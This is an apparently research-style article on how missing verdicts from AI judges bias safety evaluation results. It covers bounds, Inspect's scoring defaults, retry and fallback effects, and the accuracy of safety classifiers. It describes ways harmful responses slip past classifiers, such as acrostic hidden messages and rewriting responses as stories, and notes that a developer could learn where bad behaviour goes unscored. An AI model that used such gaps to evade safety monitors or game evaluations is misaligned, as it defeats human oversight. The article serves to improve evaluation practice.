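AI evaluations usually lose far fewer items than polls do, so the same approach gives more useful answers. Charles Manski, an economist, set it out in 1989 for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. The evaluator counts every unscored item as safe to find the lowest possible unsafe rate, and then counts every one as unsafe to find the highest:

$$(1-m)S \;\le\; T \;\le\; (1-m)S + m.$$

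The distance between the bounds is always the unscored share $m$. In the example, the true unsafe rate lies between 3.1% (31/1,000) and 9.1% (91/1,000). For the highest-severity items alone, the range is 4% to 64%, and with tenfold weighting it is 3.5% to 35.1%. Narrowing these ranges requires information beyond these data, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows for bounds of this kind.

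The bounds also work for graded scores. If a model averaged 7 out of 10 on four of the six safety items that Menezes and colleagues used, and refusals left the other two unscored, its average on all six could be anywhere from 5 to 8.

Some readers will want a single number. For polls, Dominitz and Manski recommend the middle of the range, because it keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. In the example, the middle is 6.1%. Their measure of total error, with $V$ as the number of verdicts, is

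$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(1-m)^2}{V} + m^2}.$$

This comes to 3.4 points with 940 verdicts and 3.0 points with 9,400. Only the first term under the root depends on the size of the test, so a larger test cannot bring the total below the 3 points contributed by the second. The two ends of the range are easier to interpret than the midpoint, which in a safety evaluation assumes that half of the unscored responses are unsafe. Few evaluators would believe that of a model that fails on 10% of comparable items.

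Worst-case bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing verdicts. They hold if the existing verdicts are correct and the 1,000 items are the only ones of interest. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other requests has to widen the bounds at both ends to allow for sampling error.

### When two models change places

When readers use evaluations to compare models, a small bias can reverse the ranking. Suppose a second model responds to the same 1,000 requests, the judge scores every response and 40 are unsafe (4.0%). If the evaluator drops unscored items, the first model looks safer, at 3.3%. But if 18 of its 60 unscored responses are unsafe, its true rate is 4.9% and the second model is safer.

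The evaluator can see how fragile the ranking is without knowing exactly how many responses are unsafe. The first model has 31 known unsafe responses and the second has 40, so 9 unsafe responses among the 60 unscored responses would produce a tie, and a tenth would reverse the order. Clinical researchers call this kind of threshold a tipping point. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes tipping point analysis as systematically varying the assumptions about missing data to find where a study's conclusion would change.

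A tipping point is useful only if the evaluator can say whether it is plausible. Here it is nine out of 60, or 15%, and the first model was unsafe on 10% of the highest-severity items that the judge scored. A difference of 5 points between scored and unscored items would therefore erase the lead. Such a difference is plausible, particularly if dangerous text in a response makes the judge more likely to abstain.

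Some results hold under much harsher assumptions. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial* compared treatments for chronic lung disease. In one comparison, the researchers didn't know whether 10 patients on a three-drug inhaler and 5 on a two-drug inhaler were alive after a year. The three-drug inhaler's survival advantage would have stayed statistically significant even if 8 of the 10 had died and all 5 on the two-drug inhaler had lived.

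A result usually loses statistical significance before its direction reverses. In a simulated patient registry, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* assumed progressively worse outcomes than predicted for the missing patients in the treatment group. The treatment's estimated benefit stopped being significant when those outcomes were about 4.7 points worse than predicted on the outcome scale, and it reversed at 7.2 points.

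With 1,000 items, the first model's lead of 0.7 points is within ordinary sampling error, so a careful evaluator would not make much of it. A test ten times larger is more misleading. The same lead becomes statistically significant if we treat the two results as independent samples, but with 180 unsafe responses among the 600 unscored items, the lead is still in the wrong direction. About 38 unsafe responses among the 600 would remove the significance, and 90 would produce a tie. Thirty-eight is 6.3% of the unscored items, a lower rate than among the scored items at the same level.

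If the judge abstains on the same items for both models, the comparison may be fairer, but it can still be wrong because the models could differ most on those items. If nothing is known about either model's responses to the 60 unscored items, the difference between their overall unsafe rates could be up to 6 points larger or smaller than the difference in unsafe responses on the 940 shared items, taken as a percentage of all 1,000.

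### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range of 4% to 64% for the highest-severity items looks close to useless, and statisticians have made this objection to bounds for decades. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were so conservative. Manski later revived the idea and combined it with modest assumptions. In the New York Times poll, the bounds without any assumptions ran from about 1% to 99%.

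The objection is weaker for an evaluation with 94% coverage, where the overall bounds are 6 points apart. The range is wide at the top severity level because the judge skipped 60 of 100 items, which leaves the result there largely unknown. Publishing a single figure of 10% instead doesn't add any information. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers are tempted to make stronger assumptions than they can defend because colleagues and the public reward definite answers.

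Dropping the unscored items implicitly assumes that only about 2 of the 60 unscored responses (3.3%) were unsafe. Few evaluators would defend that assumption explicitly, since 4 of the 40 scored responses at the same level (10%) were unsafe.

A better answer to the objection is to start from the worst-case bounds and add only assumptions the evaluator can justify. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) develops two ways of doing this for medical studies. The first limits the share of missing outcomes that are missing for a reason connected to the outcome. The second assumes a direction, for example that patients who dropped out did no better than those who stayed. Dominitz and Manski discuss a third, which limits how much the observed and missing groups can differ.

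The table applies these ideas to the 60 unscored items. Each row is a separate case except the fifth, which adds a limit to the fourth.

| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Unsafe among the 60 | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 60 | 3.1% to 9.1% |
| 30 of the responses are plain target refusals | 0 to 30 | 3.1% to 6.1% |
| 20 verdicts were lost when the connection dropped during grading | 2 to 42 | 3.3% to 7.3% |
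| Unscored items are at least as unsafe as scored ones of the same severity | 6 to 60 | 3.7% to 9.1% |
| The same, and at most 25 points more unsafe | 6 to 21 | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| Unscored items are exactly as unsafe as scored ones of the same severity | 6 | 3.7% |
| Unscored items are exactly as unsafe as all scored items (dropping them) | 2 | 3.3% |

The second row needs almost no assumptions, because a response that only declines a harmful request is safe and a text search can find many such responses. The third row relies on the logs. If they show that the judge had started grading 20 of the items, those items should resemble the ones it finished, and about 2 would be unsafe. An outage before the judge responded would not justify this estimate, because the judge might have refused some of those items if it had responded.

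The direction assumed in the fourth row is plausible if a test with matched responses shows that unsafe ones are more likely to set off the judge's filter. The 25-point limit in the fifth row needs firmer support. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up some of the people who didn't respond. The equivalent here would be human review of a sample of the 60.

Only the last two rows settle the comparison with the second model's 4.0%, and their assumptions are the hardest to defend. The range of 3.7% to 5.2% is much narrower than the original bounds but still includes 4.0%, so the evaluator would have to report that the ranking is undecided. A developer would then know that reviewing the missing items could change the result.

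Assumptions can also move an estimate a long way. In the poll, Dominitz and Manski first assumed that between 30% and 70% of the people who didn't respond preferred Trump, which cut the margin from 49.3 points to 19.7. When they instead assumed that Trump's support among these people was up to 10 points lower than among respondents, the margin fell to 5.1 points, but the estimate became 49.5% and Trump no longer led. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. Dominitz and Manski found no published machine-learning research that handled missing data by making weak assumptions and reporting a range.

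### A bias audit that dropped refusals

Direct evidence on how judges' abstentions change safety results is scarce. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on a related practice, discarding refusals before scoring in audits for bias against particular groups. The experiment concerns refusals by the models under test, not abstentions by the judge in a safety evaluation.

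The researchers wrote prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, they asked how the model would feel about a situation such as renting a room to the person. In the other, they asked what should be done about a situation such as a request for housing assistance. Three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, gave 360 responses to each set. The researchers removed the refusals, scored the remaining responses with seven instruments (two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four AI judges), and then ran the refusals through the same instruments.

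All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Discarding refusals removed this difference from the audit before any instrument ran.

Three instruments showed clear differences in the responses when refusals were excluded, and all three differences became smaller when refusals were included.

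| Instrument (first set of prompts) | North Korean to American ratio, refusals dropped | Ratio with refusals scored |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon, a word list | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

A polite refusal contains little biased language, so these instruments mostly scored it as clean. Llama refused more of the prompts about North Koreans, so that group received more clean scores and appeared to face less bias. Similarly, in the running example, dropping the 60 items lowers the unsafe rate from 4.9% to 3.3%, and counting them all as safe lowers it to 3.1%.

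One instrument did seem to detect the difference. The ratio from HurtLex, a list of offensive words, rose from 0.79 to 1.18 when the researchers included refusals. They traced the rise to the entry "can", which matched refusals because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77. The original search for refusals also missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe. If the researchers had not corrected this, the ratio of refusals in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

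Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias scores. They argue that a better judge would not solve the problem, because a judge that evaluates one response at a time can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another. Judge abstentions need a different remedy, because someone still has to determine whether the response was safe.

The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. Only one of the three models refused anything, all three were small, and the prompts about North Koreans may have triggered refusals related to sanctions. The experiment also had two unscored items, one refusal in each set, because the smallest judge, a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, returned unreadable verdicts on them. The researchers counted both refusals as free of bias.

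## How do evaluation tools count unscored items, and what should a report show?

An evaluator can count an unscored item as harmless, as Kashif and colleagues did, count it as unsafe, drop it, or report the missing verdict as a separate outcome. The first three options assume something about responses that nobody has judged, and evaluation software often makes this choice by default.

### Four conventions and their assumptions

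In the example of 1,000 items, the judge scored 940 responses and labeled 31 of them unsafe. The 60 items it did not score were all among the 100 most severe. The published result depends on how the evaluation tool counts those unscored items.

| Convention | Result | Assumption about the 60 unscored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 3.3% unsafe | They were unsafe as often as the 940 scored ones |
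| Count it as safe | 3.1% unsafe | All 60 were safe |
| Count it as unsafe | 9.1% unsafe | All 60 were unsafe |
| Keep it separate | 3.1% unsafe, 90.9% safe, 6.0% unscored | No assumption |

Dropping an item does no harm if the reason has nothing to do with the models. *JMed48k*, the Japanese medical exam benchmark, leaves out the same 93 questions for every model because the health ministry had withdrawn them or published no usable answer.

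A judge's abstentions can be far more selective. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied how models react to harmful requests that are partly in English and partly in Chinese or Spanish. Before the test, an AI judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, checked whether each mixed-language prompt kept the meaning of the original. It returned an empty reply for 117 of the 2,205 harmful prompts, so overall coverage was 94.7%. But 105 of those empty replies were for the 153 prompts in the chemical and biological category, so coverage was 31% there and 99.4% across the other categories.

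The researchers removed prompts without a verdict, along with any request missing one or more of its nine versions. Only 3 of the 17 chemical and biological requests reached the final set of 190. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this selection changes the population their results describe. Their categories do not rank requests by severity, and the judge read requests instead of responses, but the losses were at least as concentrated as in the invented example.

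The same study counted a missing answer against a prompt in one check but in its favour in another, where the judge rated how natural each prompt sounded. The researchers removed prompts with the lowest naturalness rating but kept those with no rating, including 72 of the 1,710 harmful prompts they analysed.

Evaluators can accidentally count unscored items as safe. This happens if a script divides the number of "unsafe" verdicts by the total number of items. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a guide to writing scoring code for Inspect, describes a default that could have the same effect, in which Inspect converts any text value it doesn't recognise to 0. If the code returns "refused" when the judge declines to score an item, the item enters the average as safe when 1 stands for an unsafe response, and as unsafe when 1 stands for a safe one.

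Counting unscored items as unsafe is cautious for a single model, because its true unsafe rate on the test set can't be higher if the existing verdicts are correct. But it can badly distort a comparison between models. In the example, the second model had a verdict on every item and an unsafe rate of 4.0%. The first model's rate is 9.1% under this convention, but it is the safer model if 8 or fewer of its 60 unscored responses were unsafe. If a filter blocks the judge on 60 requests regardless of the response, even a model that safely declined all 1,000 requests would get an unsafe rate of 6%. If the provider then tightened the filter and the judge lost 30 more verdicts on safe responses, the rate would rise by 3 percentage points with no change in the model.

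### How Inspect counts

Under UK AISI's scoring policy, Inspect's scoring code can finish in three main ways. It can return a verdict, which counts toward the average; raise an error, which leaves no score; or return an unscored result, which Inspect stores with any reason given and leaves out of the average. If the model under test doesn't follow the required answer format, Inspect's text-matching scorers mark the answer incorrect and keep it in the average, but if the judge's grade is unreadable, the item becomes unscored.

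In UK AISI's four-sample example, the accuracy of 0.5 covers only the two samples with a verdict. It would be 0.25 if both missing verdicts counted as incorrect and 0.75 if both counted as correct. Neither of Inspect's counts includes the sample with the scoring error, so a reader has to look for the error in that sample's own record.

The example also assumes that the run continues after the error, but by default Inspect stops at the first error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains how to set a tolerance instead, such as errors in up to 10% of samples. An unscored result is not an error, so it doesn't count towards this limit. A judge could in principle abstain on every item without stopping the run.

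Providers report filter blocks in different ways, so Inspect can count the same kind of block in two ways. If the block arrives as a normal response without a grade, the item is unscored. If it arrives as an interface error that reaches the scoring code, Inspect records a scoring error, which can stop the run or trigger a retry.

Inspect can retry a sample after an error, but this may rerun the whole sample, including the model under test, which can then give a different response. UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results because inputs that cause errors get more attempts. It recommends checking whether retried samples score differently from the rest.

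In a safety evaluation the shift could be large. Suppose each of the 100 most severe requests has a 22% chance of drawing an unsafe response, and a filter blocks the judge on 82% of unsafe responses and 54% of safe ones. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of producing a verdict, so after five retries about 95% of the items have one. But only 10% of those verdicts are "unsafe", which is still less than half the true rate, because unsafe responses are more likely to be thrown away and replaced. Since few verdicts are missing, a reader has little sign of the problem. An evaluator can avoid this by sending the original response to the judge again instead of generating a new one.

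Averaging repeated runs can also hide missing verdicts. Evaluators often run each item several times because a model's answers vary. By default, Inspect averages the runs of each item before counting scored and unscored samples. If one run is correct and another is unscored, the item's average is 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored sample and no unscored ones.

Suppose the evaluator in the example runs every item five times, and the judge abstains on 60% of the runs at the highest severity level, independently each time. The chance that an item gets no verdict at all is

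$$0.6^5 \approx 7.8\%.$$

Inspect would report about 8 unscored items out of 1,000, a coverage of 99.2%, although the judge gave no verdict on 300 of 5,000 runs, all at the highest level. This undercount doesn't occur if the judge refuses the same items on every run, as it did in Menezes and colleagues' study. The log keeps the scores of individual runs, so an evaluator can count the unscored runs there. It is also safest to take the reasons for missing scores from the individual runs, since averaging can discard reasons that differ between runs.

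Custom scoring code can make missing verdicts even harder to notice. It can return an empty value, which UK AISI intends for items outside the scorer's scope, such as an essay question in a set of coding tests. An item with an empty value gets no score and is not included in the unscored count. If a programmer uses the empty value when a judge fails, the only sign of the missing verdict is that the scored and unscored counts add up to less than the number of items in the test set.

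Inspect normally scores a target model's response even if the provider flags it as a refusal, but an evaluator can use another setting to treat such refusals as errors. In a safety evaluation, doing so could remove some of the safest responses from the average.

### Rules in other benchmarks

Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* is a version of an existing jailbreak benchmark, written for Inspect, with 324 requests that a safe model should refuse. The judge records whether the model refused, with $r$ equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, each on a five-point scale. The score is

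$$(1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2},$$

so higher scores are worse. The benchmark skips any judgement with a missing or invalid field.

This rule can discard an item whose score is already known. If the judge records a refusal, the score is 0 whatever the other two ratings are. If the judge leaves out those ratings, the rule would still remove this safe response from the average and make the model look worse. When the judge abstains on a harmful response, the model looks better.

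The software company DataRobot takes a different approach in its *safety_refusal* benchmark, which scores a safe response 1 and an unsafe one 0. The content filter on the company's gateway can reject a judge's request that contains an adversarial prompt. The benchmark marks such cases inconclusive, because a 0 would count the judge's failure as an unsafe response from the model under test. This keeps the individual record accurate, but readers of the summary also need to know how many cases were inconclusive and whether the average includes them.

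*JMed48k* counts every non-answer as wrong, even one caused by a network error or timeout, so each model's overall accuracy has the same denominator of 12,484 questions. The benchmark uses fixed rules instead of an AI judge to compare each answer with the official key, so a missing answer is usually due to the model or the system running it.

If dangerous responses set off an AI judge's filter, dropping unscored items rewards a developer for its model's worst responses, even though the model doesn't control whether it gets a verdict. This is a good reason to count unscored items as unsafe when a single model has to meet a fixed limit before release. It is a weaker reason in a ranking, where the size of the penalty depends on the judge's filter.

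### Comparing results with different gaps

Bellibatlu and colleagues faced the same problem in *JudgeSense*, which mainly measured how often a judge gave the same verdict on an item under two wordings of the instructions. They counted unreadable output as a disagreement because the judge had completed an answer. When the provider flagged a refusal, they removed the pair because the judge had been stopped before it reached a verdict. Treating "refused" as a third kind of verdict would have given a perfect consistency score to a judge that refused everything.

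They also report how often a judge refused overall, under only one of the two wordings, and under both. The rate of refusal under only one wording shows whether a harmless change in wording can determine if the judge answers. Discarding refusals would remove this information.

Removing the refused pairs leaves each judge with a different set of items, so Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the comparisons on the items that every judge had answered under both wordings. They also report a punitive figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

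Safety evaluators can compare models in the same way. If unscored items are dropped, the first model in the example appears safer than the second, with 3.3% of its responses unsafe against 4.0%. But suppose 14 of the second model's 40 unsafe responses were to the 60 requests for which the first model has no verdict. On the 940 shared items, the second model then has 26 unsafe responses (2.8%) and the first has 31 (3.3%), so the second appears safer. The second model also has the lower punitive figure, 4.0% against 9.1%.

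These two comparisons still can't settle the ranking. The shared items leave out most of the highest-severity ones, and the punitive figure penalises only the model with missing verdicts. A report that gave both figures with the bounds would at least show that which model leads depends on how the evaluator counts missing verdicts.

### A report table

The table below shows what an evaluator could publish for the first model. It adds invented reasons for the missing verdicts and an invented review in which people judged 20 of the 60 unscored responses, chosen at random, and found 6 unsafe.

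| | Lower severity | Highest severity | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items planned | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Items scored by the judge | 900 | 40 | 940 |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 94% |
| Unscored: safety filter | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Unscored: refusal in the judge's own words | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Unscored: unreadable output | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Unscored: technical error | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsafe among scored | 27 | 4 | 31 |
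| Scored-only rate | 3.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Worst-case bounds | 3.0% | 4% to 64% | 3.1% to 9.1% |
| Unscored items reviewed by people | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe among those reviewed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bounds after human review | 3.0% | 10% to 50% | 3.7% to 7.7% |

The human verdicts have their own rows so that a reader can see what they changed. Here they raise the lowest possible overall rate from 3.1% to 3.7%, which is above the scored-only rate. After human review, 40 of the highest-severity responses are still unjudged.

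Reporting why items are missing helps readers interpret the final numbers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, none of the 28 copyright requests remained after screening, and the chemical and biological requests had almost disappeared too. The judge had given a verdict on every version of the copyright requests, mostly negative, whereas the chemical and biological requests disappeared because the judge gave no verdict. A table of only the final numbers would not show this difference.

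The report should also state the judge's exact version and instructions, the date, the output length limit and the retry rule. These details affect coverage as well as the verdicts. Changing the judge alone could create or remove a gap in coverage, since the judges in *JudgeSense* refused the same items at very different rates. Bellibatlu and colleagues stored the model name that the provider reported with every call, which makes it possible to detect unannounced version changes later. Zhou and colleagues could not do this for their two main models under test because the providers returned no version identifier, so they tied those results to the query date. If an evaluation repeats each item, the table should count runs as well as items.

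### A minimum coverage for each severity level

An evaluator could also decide in advance how much coverage a safety claim needs. Inspect's error tolerance is a partial precedent, but it applies to the whole test and counts only errors. The example run would pass a 10% tolerance even if all 60 missing verdicts were errors, because they make up only 6% of the items. A separate limit for each severity level would catch the 60% loss among the most severe items.

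*JudgeSense*, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, gives no main result for a judge on a task with fewer than 100 usable items. When their account ran out of credit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17 usable items on one task and Claude Opus 4.7 had 80, so the researchers left both results blank. They had added this minimum about 70 minutes after saving the first judge's full results, and they disclose that it was not preregistered. They also set a minimum for how consistent a judge had to be with itself. They found that this second minimum made their largest effect look bigger, and they reported the results with and without it.

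The worst-case bounds suggest how to choose a minimum for a safety claim. Suppose a developer wants to claim that at most a share $L$ of responses at some severity level are unsafe. Without further assumptions about the missing verdicts, the upper bound has to be no higher than $L$. Even if every scored response is safe, the upper bound equals the unscored share, so the coverage at that level has to satisfy

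$$C_s \ge 1-L.$$

A claim of "at most 5% unsafe" therefore needs at least 95% coverage at that level. The evaluator can fix this minimum before seeing any results, because it depends only on the claim. If the judge finds some unsafe responses, the requirement becomes stricter. With a scored-only rate $S_s$ at that level, it is

$$C_s \ge \frac{1-L}{1-S_s}.$$

With a limit of 15% and a scored-only rate of 10%, coverage must be at least 94.4%. At 40% coverage, the example model could not meet a limit below 60% at the highest level, even if all 40 verdicts were "safe".

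Human verdicts can count towards the minimum coverage, since coverage depends on whether anyone has judged the response. Evaluators could accept lower coverage by making an assumption about the missing responses, but they would have to state and defend that assumption next to the claim.

A coverage rule needs a minimum number of items as well as a minimum percentage, because when a level has few items, even full coverage leaves the unsafe rate uncertain. If 40 responses are a random sample of those the model might give, and all are safe, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is still about 7%. It takes 59 safe responses out of 59 to bring the limit below 5%.

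If a level falls short, the evaluator should make no safety claim about it but still publish the numbers. Withholding the whole result would hide the gap, and reporting a failure would count missing verdicts as unsafe.

### What existing guidance adds

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. All three help with missing verdicts if evaluators apply them broadly enough. The experts' sample should include unscored items, because checking only scored items tests the judge's accuracy only when it answers. Reports have to show the bounds beside an ordinary confidence interval, which ignores missing verdicts.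 The documented configuration should include the rules for retries and unreadable output.

Anthropic also tests models in simulated conversations and, as Business Standard reports, fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point. If a judge grades each turn separately, one unscored turn leaves the conversation undecided unless the model failed on another turn. If each turn has a 98% chance of being scored, independently of the others, about 82% of ten-turn conversations would have a verdict on every turn.

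Government guidance is more general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to give people enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. NAAIMES expects businesses and governments to rely on such measurements when deciding how to adopt AI. A buyer who sees an unsafe rate of 3.3% would need to know that the rate leaves out most of the highest-severity items.

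Clinical trials have a more specific convention. Researchers following CONSORT, a widely used reporting standard for randomised trials, show how many people entered each group, how many were lost and why, and how many the analysis included. The first rows of the report table give the same information for test items. Trials also offer a precedent for counting missing outcomes as failures, since studies of stop-smoking treatments commonly count participants who drop out as still smoking. This gives a cautious success rate for each group, but it can make the treatment look better than it is if more people drop out of the untreated group.

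### Objections to publishing the gaps

A 13-row table is long for readers who want to know whether a model is safe, so most of it can go in an appendix, as long as the main point is in the headline. One sentence is enough for the example: "The judge found 3.3% of 940 scored responses unsafe; after human review, the rate across all 1,000 lies between 3.7% and 7.7%, with 40 of the 100 most severe responses still unjudged." If every item has a verdict, the evaluator can say so.

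Gaming a coverage target is harder to prevent. The target gives evaluators a reason to choose a judge that always answers, even when it is guessing, or to remove items that are hard to score. A fixed test plan makes removals visible, but someone has to check a sample of the verdicts to detect guessing, so a report that publishes coverage should also publish the judge's agreement with people at each severity level. Targets could also encourage evaluators to regenerate responses until one is scored, so the report should include the number of retries.

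A detailed table could also show outsiders which topics the judge can't assess. This would be of limited use to someone planning to misuse the model under test, because the table would not show whether the model answers requests on those topics. It could be more useful to a developer trying to pass an outside evaluation, who would learn where bad behaviour is likely to go unscored. The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the counts for each severity level and giving the breakdown by topic only to regulators and independent reviewers. Keeping the whole table private would not stop a developer that runs its own evaluations, since it already has the logs.

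## Can another automated judge fill the gap?

In the running example, 60 of the 100 highest-severity responses have no verdict, 45 of them because a safety filter blocked the judge. People could judge all 60, but an evaluator will usually try automated remedies first. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | What it can recover | What it usually leaves unscored |
|---|---|---|
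| Same judge again | Network errors, timeouts, occasional filter blocks | Refusals that recur every time |
| Provider's fallback model | Filter blocks in categories that have a fallback | Network errors, refusals in the judge's own words |
| Local safety classifier | Filter blocks, refusals, network errors | Items on which its own output is unreadable |
| Panel of judges | Items that one member cannot score | Items on which most members abstain or the votes split |
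| Approved access with different filters | Filter blocks | Refusals that the judge learned in training |

### Asking the same judge again

Resending an item takes one more call. It suits network errors and sometimes works on filter blocks. It doesn't help when a judge refuses the same item every time, like the one in Menezes and colleagues' study, and a judge at its least random setting will tend to repeat an unreadable answer. Technical failures can also recur. UK AISI describes runs in which a few samples hang, the process dies, and the same samples hang again on the retry.

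UK AISI's warning that retries give some kinds of input extra attempts was about whole samples, but resending only the judge's request has a related problem. Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, quotes that paper's warning that regenerating interrupted responses from scratch favours short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. A filter could favour "safe" verdicts in the same way. Suppose a judge would call a borderline response unsafe on half of its attempts. Its explanations of "unsafe" verdicts repeat more of the dangerous detail, so the filter stops 80% of them and only 20% of the "safe" ones. The share of surviving verdicts that are "unsafe" is then

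$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=20\%.$$

After five attempts, 97% of such items have a verdict, which leaves few missing verdicts that could reveal the bias. Comparing retried samples with the rest, as UK AISI recommends, would find nothing here because the filter distorts first attempts and retries equally. Detecting the bias would require human labels.

### A provider's fallback model

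When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request, developers can have it sent to another Claude model. By default, Anthropic picks that model based on the category of the refusal, but developers can instead name up to three models to try in order. Only a classifier block triggers the fallback, so the evaluator still receives rate-limit errors, server errors and any refusal that the judge writes itself. Blocks in the reasoning category have no recommended fallback. Claude Haiku 5.5, the judge that returned 117 empty replies in Zhou and colleagues' study, has no server-side fallback, so evaluators who use it have to send the second request from their own software.

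The second model may be a weaker judge. Anthropic sets safeguards according to each model's capability, and a flagged request may go to a less capable model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a manual page for Inspect, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Claude Fable 5. If the filter reacts to dangerous content, the older model will tend to judge the most severe items.

Some details of the service affect which model judges an item and whether the item is scored at all. When the evaluator streams the output, the fallback model continues from the first model's text, so its verdict may follow an explanation that the first model half finished. Without streaming, the fallback model starts afresh. For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. An evaluator who grades a transcript turn by turn in one conversation might then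 get the second model's verdict on harmless turns as well. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the refusal stands, so the share of items scored can vary with traffic.

Each response from Anthropic includes the name of the model that produced it, and Inspect logs every handoff, including those during scoring. The evaluator should switch the option on only for the judge. If it is also on for the model under test, some responses in the results will come from a different model.

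### A safety classifier on the evaluator's own machine

An evaluator can download and run an open-weight classifier, so no provider can block the request or close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, reports that submitting harmful queries for judgement frequently led to account suspensions, which is one reason it left out proprietary models.

Local classifiers still leave some items unscored. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them on 35,508 responses to Chinese prompts that disguised a risky request, for example by splitting it into fragments. The researchers could not convert 625 of the outputs from one classifier, NeMo Guard, into verdicts. That is under 2%, far better than losing 60% of the highest-severity items.

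Accuracy is the bigger problem. The best of the seven, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 64% of the unsafe responses, and WildGuard caught 23%. Six of the seven agreed with the reference labels on 80–84% of responses, but labeling every response safe would have scored about 80%. On responses that hid a message in the first characters of successive lines, no classifier caught more than 27% of the unsafe ones. Some of the disagreement with the reference labels may reflect different rules. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe, and a classifier built for another policy might reasonably label it safe. Their reference labels also came mostly from other AI judges, with experts checking samples.

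Other tests find similar weaknesses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) found responses harder to classify than prompts on all three benchmarks that label both. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 safety classifiers using F1, a score that combines missed harm and false alarms, with 100% being perfect. Under one type of attack, two of the strongest classifiers fell to about 35% and 30% on final responses. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote responses as stories while keeping their meaning. The HarmBench classifier then missed 36% of harmful responses, up from 12%, but Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before.

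### How far accuracy fell in "A Coin Flip for Safety"

The audit put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open-weight models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses. People then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% on whether the response was harmful. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled responses (22%) as harmful.

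The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy depended on the model that wrote the response and the attack that produced it. With direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Changing the decision threshold didn't make JailJudge, another of the four, reliable. On Llama's responses, its score for ranking harmful responses above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

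These figures are lower than an evaluator would see in an ordinary run. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Judges that share StrongREJECT's mistakes would also do badly on it. The study didn't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT had missed. But a fallback judge also scores a selected set, and the audit shows that a judge's published accuracy may not hold on such a set.

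*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges scored most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This helps researchers compare attacks. In a safety evaluation, however, removing the requests that judges find hard would replace wrong verdicts with missing ones.

### Panels of judges

A panel can have lower coverage than a single judge. In Inspect, according to UK AISI, a grade wins only if more than half of the full panel returns it, and a judge without a readable grade doesn't lower that threshold. Suppose three judges each abstain on 60% of the highest-severity items, independently of one another. At least two of them answer on

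$$3\times0.4^2\times0.6+0.4^3=35.2\%$$

of the items, compared with 40% for one judge alone. A panel improves coverage only if most of its members rarely abstain. If the first judge joins two local classifiers that always answer and agree on 80% of items, coverage rises to 88%, because the first judge can settle 40% of the disagreements. The remaining 12% are items on which the two classifiers disagree, so they are likely to be hard ones.

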